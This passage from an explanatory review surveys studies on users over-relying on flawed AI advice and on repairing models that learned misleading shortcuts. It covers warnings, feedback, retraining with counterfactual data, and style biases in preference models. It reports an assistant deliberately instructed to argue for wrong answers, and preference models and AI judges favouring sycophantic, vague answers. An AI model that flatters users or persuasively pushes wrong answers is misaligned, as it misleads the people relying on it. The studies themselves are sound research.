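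With the hotel reviews, the descriptions seem to have helped mainly on reviews that did not have a description. On those reviews, compared with people working without the AI, people with only the AI were roughly 14 points more accurate, and people who also saw descriptions were roughly 21 points more accurate. A warning about certain reviews may have reassured users about the rest. This is useful if the developer has found all the important failures, but it could increase over-reliance on the AI when it fails in ways the developer missed.

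Users could have gained much more from the warnings on reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so someone who knows that the AI is right on only 20% of a group of reviews can reverse its answers for that group and be right on 80%. Following the AI on all 30 reviews gives 22 right answers, while reversing it in both problem groups gives 26. Participants did not do this, perhaps because the notice included the AI's accuracy but no advice on how to use it. The woodpecker notice listed the two species that the AI confused, so users could see the alternative to its answer.

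Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be short, suggest an action and cover only common or serious failures, because people stop reading frequent alerts. The main drawback is the work for the developer, who has to find the failures and update the descriptions whenever the model changes.

### Letting users debug the model

Practice might help users spot errors in AI advice. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. An AI system gave them advice, and coloured highlights marked the ten words that most influenced the system. Participants judged ten reviews, did an exercise and then judged ten more. The advice was right for eight reviews in each set.

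The exercise used eight other reviews. Participants corrected highlights that seemed wrong and said whether the advice was right, then learned which corrections they had missed. For example, the AI might have treated "hotel" or "I" as a sign of a fake review, although the researchers' guidelines said such words were usually neutral. A control group judged the same eight reviews without making corrections or receiving feedback.

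The exercise was meant to teach people to recognise irrelevant words in an explanation, but the researchers did not show that those words caused the wrong advice. They therefore tested how the exercise affected reliance on wrong advice in general, whatever the cause of the error.

After the exercise, when people started with the wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 30% of cases, down from 38%. When they started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 61% of cases, down from 64%. Accuracy fell from 67% to 63%.

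He and colleagues suggest that the exercise exposed people to the AI's weaknesses too early. Half of the advice in the exercise was wrong, compared with a fifth in the main task, so participants could have concluded that the AI was worse than it was. However, they already underestimated it before the exercise, when they thought it was right on about six reviews in ten, and this estimate barely changed in two of the three groups that did the exercise.

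Debugging may not have caused the decline. Changes in reliance did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the control group. The study took people 51 minutes on average instead of the expected 30, so tiredness could have contributed. Participants also found the training mentally demanding. The experiment gives no reason to expect a benefit from this kind of training, but it does not show that the training does harm.

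### Feedback after each answer

Users can also learn from finding out whether the advice was right. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) first answered 30 two-option reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it was always right, right half of the time, or always wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

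In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one participants had been unsure about. With feedback after each conversation, the assistant changed the minds of 95% of people if it had been right on the first four questions and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. The instructions had told everyone that the assistant might be wrong and that they should think critically, but without feedback, this general warning did not lead people to discount an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row.

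The third experiment assigned people to feedback or no feedback at random. The fifth question was now one that participants had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many people it persuaded:

| Assistant's earlier advice | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

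Feedback protected people from an assistant with a bad record but made them more vulnerable to an error by one with a good record. They had learned how reliable the assistant was overall, but not how to recognise a wrong answer. The first experiment suggests the same, because on the fifth question people accepted 76% of right advice and 82% of wrong advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

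A model that has learned a shortcut often resembles the assistant with a good record, because it is right in most cases and fails when the misleading feature suggests the wrong answer. Suppose the feature appears in one case in 20, and the model is wrong in half of those cases and right in all others. A user then sees an average of one error in every 40 answers. Feedback on each answer would mostly teach the user to trust the model. The user would need to see many cases with the feature, or a separate error rate for them, to learn where the model fails.

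Jones and colleagues tested wrong advice in general. They instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary chatbot would probably persuade fewer people. Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer soon enough for the user to learn from it, which is often impossible for questions about a career or a diet.

### Choosing an intervention

The experiments differ in how directly they bear on misleading features:

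| Intervention | What researchers tested it on | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Showing training data | Misleading feature: race linked to emotion | False reassurance |
| Flags instead of instructions | Misleading features: race and religion | Users follow less unbiased advice too |
| Confidence indicators | Misleading feature: a confidence level unrelated to accuracy | Users misunderstand the figure |
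| Describing failures | Wrong advice on recognisable kinds of case | The developer must find the failures first |
| Debugging exercise | Wrong advice in general | Mental effort |
| Disclaimer | Wrong advice in general | Users stop noticing it |
| Uncertainty highlighting | Wrong advice in general | Confident errors stay unmarked |
| Implicit answer | Wrong advice in general | Extra time |
| Feedback | Wrong advice in general | Greater trust in a good model's rare errors |

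When the developer knows which feature causes the failure, the most promising option is to warn users about it in the cases where it occurs. The warning should name the feature, state how often the advice is wrong in those cases and suggest what to do instead. If the feature stands in for something else, the warning must also explain the link. The loan reviewers, for example, needed to be told which colleges enrolled mostly women.

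As with the gendered highlights, users should then set the advice aside only if they judge those cases more accurately on their own. Even when they do, a flag is safer than an instruction to ignore the advice. Hiding the prediction is riskier because clinicians may take its absence to mean that the patient is healthy, which the Michigan team suspected had happened in its 2025 experiment.

Developers cannot give users a specific warning if nobody knows which feature is causing errors. A general disclaimer takes little effort to include, but developers should not count on it. Showing users the raw training data is also unlikely to reveal the problem. A better approach is to collect the outcomes of past advice and look for groups of cases with unusually many errors, since people notice bias in a system's performance more readily than in its data. Black participants were more alert to the skewed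 face images, which suggests that developers should also ask people from groups that a bias could harm to review the system. Once developers find a pattern, they can include it in a failure description.

General warnings do little to help users who cannot check a chatbot's answers, because if the chatbot is usually right, rejecting its answers at random discards more right answers than wrong ones. These users need a source that is easy to open and understand, or a person who can judge the answer. For example, when a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, the chatbot could refer them to a pharmacist if it often gets that kind of question wrong.

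## Correcting the training data and the model

Once an audit has found a misleading feature, developers can rebalance the training data, add counterfactual pairs or train the model to ignore the feature. These repairs reduce the number of errors that reach users, whereas a warning leaves the errors in place for users to catch.

Delzer and Bender compared methods of all three kinds. Their skewed set of tissue slides comes from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. Each of the two rare combinations of hospital and diagnosis appears in only eight of the 800 training images.

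### Rebalancing the data

The simplest repair is to keep equal numbers of images from each combination of hospital and diagnosis, so that the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis. But with eight images in the smallest groups, the developer can keep only 32. *Deep feature reweighting* can work with so few images because it retrains only the network's final layer. It assumes that the network has already learned to recognise cancer but gives too much weight to colour.

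Another method, *group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation), keeps all the images. During training, it gives more weight to the combinations that the model gets most wrong.

Both methods work poorly if the network has memorised the rare images. In most of the tests, the network already classified all the balanced images correctly before the repair, so the methods had little error to learn from. Images that the network had never seen would have worked better, but Delzer and Bender gave every method the same data to keep the comparison fair.

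Rebalancing can also lower a model's score on ordinary test data, as it did for Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network. Developers should therefore evaluate a corrected model on balanced data or on data from another source.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

If the rare combinations hardly exist, a developer can create them. *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* does this in four steps:

1. Software alters each image slightly until the model changes its answer.
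2. An expert checks whether the correct answer has changed too.
3. If only the colour has changed, the altered image keeps its original label and joins the training data.
4. The developer retrains the model on the larger dataset.

A model that relies on colour will often change its answer when only the colour changes. The method therefore produces many images of the rare combinations without anyone having to label the feature beforehand.

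The drawback is the expert's workload. Delzer and Bender generated four altered versions of each image, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 training and validation images. Their expert was a second network trained on balanced data, which a developer with this problem would not have. The developer would need a human expert instead, who might find it hard to say whether a subtly altered tissue slide still shows cancer.

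### Training the model to ignore a labelled feature

The third approach needs labels that show which images contain the feature. As in concept activation, the developer uses them to find the direction in the network's internal activity that represents the feature. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ × (sensitivity to the feature)²

where λ sets how heavily to penalise the model for using the feature. A related method, *projection*, removes the feature's direction from the network's internal activity instead of penalising its use.

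Both methods can damage the model's use of relevant evidence if the network represents that evidence in a similar way to the misleading feature. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) call this "collateral damage" in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. They repaired a model that had learned to use an artificial timestamp in images of the digestive tract. On a test set without the bias, the model's accuracy was 83% when they applied projection to every image and 97% when they applied it only to images that seemed to contain the timestamp.

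### How the repairs compared

Delzer and Bender tested five methods on nine versions of five image datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations of label and feature so that rare combinations count as much as common ones. In the last column, the cancer images came mostly from one of two hospitals, while the healthy images came equally from both.

| Repair | Mean of the nine tests | Tissue slides, both classes skewed | Tissue slides, one class skewed |
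|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 55.3 | 75.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8 | 63.2 | 81.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 72.6 | 81.0 |
| Projection | 75.2 | 72.1 | 81.5 |
| Penalty on the feature | 78.9 | 81.3 | 75.1 |
| Counterfactual images | 84.1 | 78.7 | 75.4 |

Counterfactual images gave the best result in six of the nine tests. But on the tissue slides with one skewed class, neither they nor the penalty helped, and the simplest method did best. Delzer and Bender could not find out why the counterfactual images failed there. A developer therefore has to test several methods rather than choose one by its average ranking.

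Choosing between repairs is difficult when the validation data contains few rare cases. Most of the validation sets had only two images of each rare combination, so a poor repair could look good if the repaired model got both right.

All the methods except counterfactual images also require labels showing which images contain the feature, and the results above used correct labels. When the researchers instead obtained labels by grouping the model's heatmaps, the labels were usable for only five of the nine datasets. With these labels, the penalty lowered the score of a model for classifying ovarian follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%.

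The datasets were small, each had one planted or known misleading feature, and all the models had the same architecture. The ranking could change with more data or several misleading features at once.

### The chest drain

In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) combined two of these approaches to repair a model that detects collapsed lungs. They built a system in which clinicians describe what they need in ordinary language and Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, develops the model.

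A clinician pointed out that the model might use chest drains as a shortcut and asked the agent to prevent this. The NIH X-rays used for training had no drain labels, so the agent proposed training a separate drain detector on a small labelled dataset. The clinician agreed. On test images, the detector found every drain and was right 97.1% of the time.

The agent used the detector to label the remaining X-rays, then balanced the training images across the combinations of drain and collapsed lung (each present or absent). It also used *adversarial training*, in which one part of the network is trained to detect drains from the model's internal activity while the rest is trained to prevent that detection.

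After the repair, the partial correlation between drains and predictions of a collapsed lung fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that were on images with a drain fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no role. The model also became better at detecting collapsed lungs on images without drains in every patient group tested. At a hospital in Nagoya, for example, the AUC rose from 0.701 to 0.898.

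The repair also changed which collapsed lungs the model misses. Images without drains accounted for 84% of the missed cases before the repair and 32% afterwards. This is an improvement for emergency departments, where patients have not yet been treated. But the repaired model detects 68% of collapsed lungs on images without a drain and only 55% on images with one. Lungs that a drain has partly re-expanded may be harder to recognise, or the training may have overcorrected the model's reliance on drains. The agent's instructions for users say the model is not validated for patients who already have a drain.

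These measurements depend on the drain detector, which supplied labels for both the repair and the tests. If the detector misses an unusual type of drain, the model could still use that drain as a shortcut without the tests revealing it.

### Training on edited X-rays

*RoentMod*, which adds a disease to an existing X-ray, can also provide training data. Its developers trained a model on real NIH scans and edited versions of them, so the training data included the same chest with and without each disease. They wanted to stop the model from treating one disease as evidence of another.

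On NIH test images, the model's AUC for pneumonia was 0.746, compared with 0.678 for an existing model trained only on real NIH scans. For fluid in the lungs, it was 0.901 compared with 0.766. On images from other hospitals, the model did better than the existing one on five of six findings, but some gains were small. For pneumonia at a Spanish hospital, for example, the AUC was 0.675 compared with 0.664. Other differences between the two models' training could account for part of the improvement.

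The edited images are imperfect counterfactual pairs. For the six diseases the developers kept, radiologists found the requested disease in 89–99% of images. But an enlarged heart also appeared in at least 35% of the images for every other disease. A model trained on such images could learn to associate an enlarged heart with those diseases.

The repaired model also had a new fault, which its developers call a slight "reverse" shortcut. Every edited image was meant to show exactly one disease, so the model learned to give lower probabilities to other diseases when one was present. Real patients often have several diseases, and a clinician who relies on the model could miss one of them.

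### Preference models that reward style

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar correction to preference models. It studied five features of chatbot answers: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions. It then rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, and rewrote that version to remove the feature. Comparing the two rewritten versions reduces the risk of mistaking a general effect of rewriting for an effect of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

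The researchers calculated two figures for each preference model:

- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the answer with more of the feature.
- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority prefer different answers.

Both are necessary because a model can favor a feature as often as people do and still choose different answers in individual cases. If people and the model each choose the flattering answer in half of the pairs, they could differ on every pair.

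Four preference models trained on the same public dataset had an average miscalibration of 39.4%. They preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs (people did in 33.7%) and the answer with more jargon in 47.5% (people did in 20.9%). They preferred answers with lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists just as much. Three language models used as judges, including GPT-4o, preferred sycophantic answers in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people did so in about half.

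Jargon illustrates how such a preference can arise. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. But when different raters compared answers to different questions, they rarely preferred jargon if little else differed. Jargon may often accompany better content in the training data, which would make it a spurious feature, but the differences in raters and questions could also explain the results.

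To repair the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature. GPT-4o added it to the answer that people had rejected, and the other answer remained the preferred one. The researchers retrained the models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, with some ordinary examples added for structure and jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

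| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% confidence interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of preference models hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are statistically clear. Three of the researchers judged vagueness because the questions required expertise, so independent raters should check that improvement, which was the largest.

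The repair can overcorrect. The new pairs always put the feature in the worse answer, which trains the model to penalize the feature even where people like it. This probably explains the result for lists. Adding the feature to the preferred answer equally often would train the model to treat it as unrelated to quality.

The human judgements were also an unreliable standard for length and sycophancy. On the researchers' measure, agreement among three raters was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, while random choices between the two answers would average 75%. With so little agreement about which answer was better, even a good correction might not have reduced miscalibration much.

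Retraining on length, jargon and vagueness together worked about as well as retraining on each separately. The skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human figure. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the retrained preference models, so the effect on the answers users would read is unknown.

### Repair or warning?

The effects of a repair and a warning can be compared with a simple calculation:

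harmed decisions = share of cases affected × model's error rate in those cases × share of wrong advice that users follow

Suppose a misleading feature affects 10% of cases, the model is wrong in 60% of those, and users follow 80% of wrong advice. Suppose also that a repair cuts the model's error rate in the affected cases from 60% to 20%, while a warning cuts the share of wrong advice users follow from 80% to 60%.

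| | Model's error rate in affected cases | Wrong advice followed | Harmed decisions, out of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 80% | 4.8% |
| Warning | 60% | 60% | 3.6% |
| Repair | 20% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Both | 20% | 60% | 1.2% |

The repair prevents more harm because it removes two-thirds of the errors, while the warning stops users from following a quarter of them. To match the repair, the warning would have to cut the share of wrong advice that users follow to about 27%. A repair of this size is plausible because the penalty method reduced the error rate for the worst combination from 91% to 31% on the tissue slides with two skewed classes.

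The calculation assumes that the repair adds no errors in the other 90% of cases. If users also follow 80% of wrong advice in those cases, an increase of about 4.4 percentage points in the model's error rate there would cancel the benefit.

It also assumes that the warning does not make users reject correct advice. The model is correct in 40% of the affected cases, or 4% of all cases. If the warning made users reject an extra 20% of this correct advice and decide wrongly as a result, another 0.8% of all decisions would be wrong. The warning's net benefit would shrink from 1.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

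The figures assume that users follow wrong advice as often after the repair as before. Even if they followed all the wrong advice, the repaired model would harm 2% of decisions, which is still fewer than with the warning alone. But a warning is usually quicker to introduce, so a developer can use one while working on the repair.

### Why users need testing again

Bharadwaj and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, Delzer and Bender, Pahde and colleagues and the developers of *RoentMod* all tested repaired models, but none measured users' reliance before and after a repair. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, six clinicians tried the coding agent and rated the experience of working with it, but they did not make diagnoses with the repaired model. Three of the six said such models need extensive external testing before clinical use.

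Users' habits may outlast the fault that caused them. People in Vicente and Matute's experiments kept making an AI's errors after they stopped receiving its advice, so users of a repaired model might also keep applying a rule they learned from the old one. Others may continue to distrust the model. Suppose the developer in the example repairs the model but leaves the warning in place, and users reject 40% of all advice in the affected cases. The advice is now correct in 80% of those cases, so users reject correct advice in 3.2% of all cases. If they decide wrongly whenever they reject correct advice, their errors cancel the repair's entire gain.

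A new shortcut may also replace the old one, as happened with the reverse shortcut in the edited X-rays. Users could be unprepared for this change. A clinician who has learned that the original model rarely misses a collapsed lung in patients with drains would over-rely on the repaired version, which misses 45% of these cases.

A corrected chatbot may still word its remaining errors persuasively, because training against jargon and vagueness does not necessarily remove a confident tone. Users may also check a more accurate system less often. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who received feedback were more easily persuaded by a wrong answer if the assistant had been right before.

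A developer can test for these problems by repeating the original reliance experiment with the repaired model and the errors it still makes. Comparing people who used the original model with newcomers of similar expertise would help show whether old habits persist. The new experiment needs more cases because wrong advice is rarer after a repair. If the error rate in affected cases falls from 60% to 20%, the developer needs three times as many of those cases to observe the same number of responses to wrong advice.
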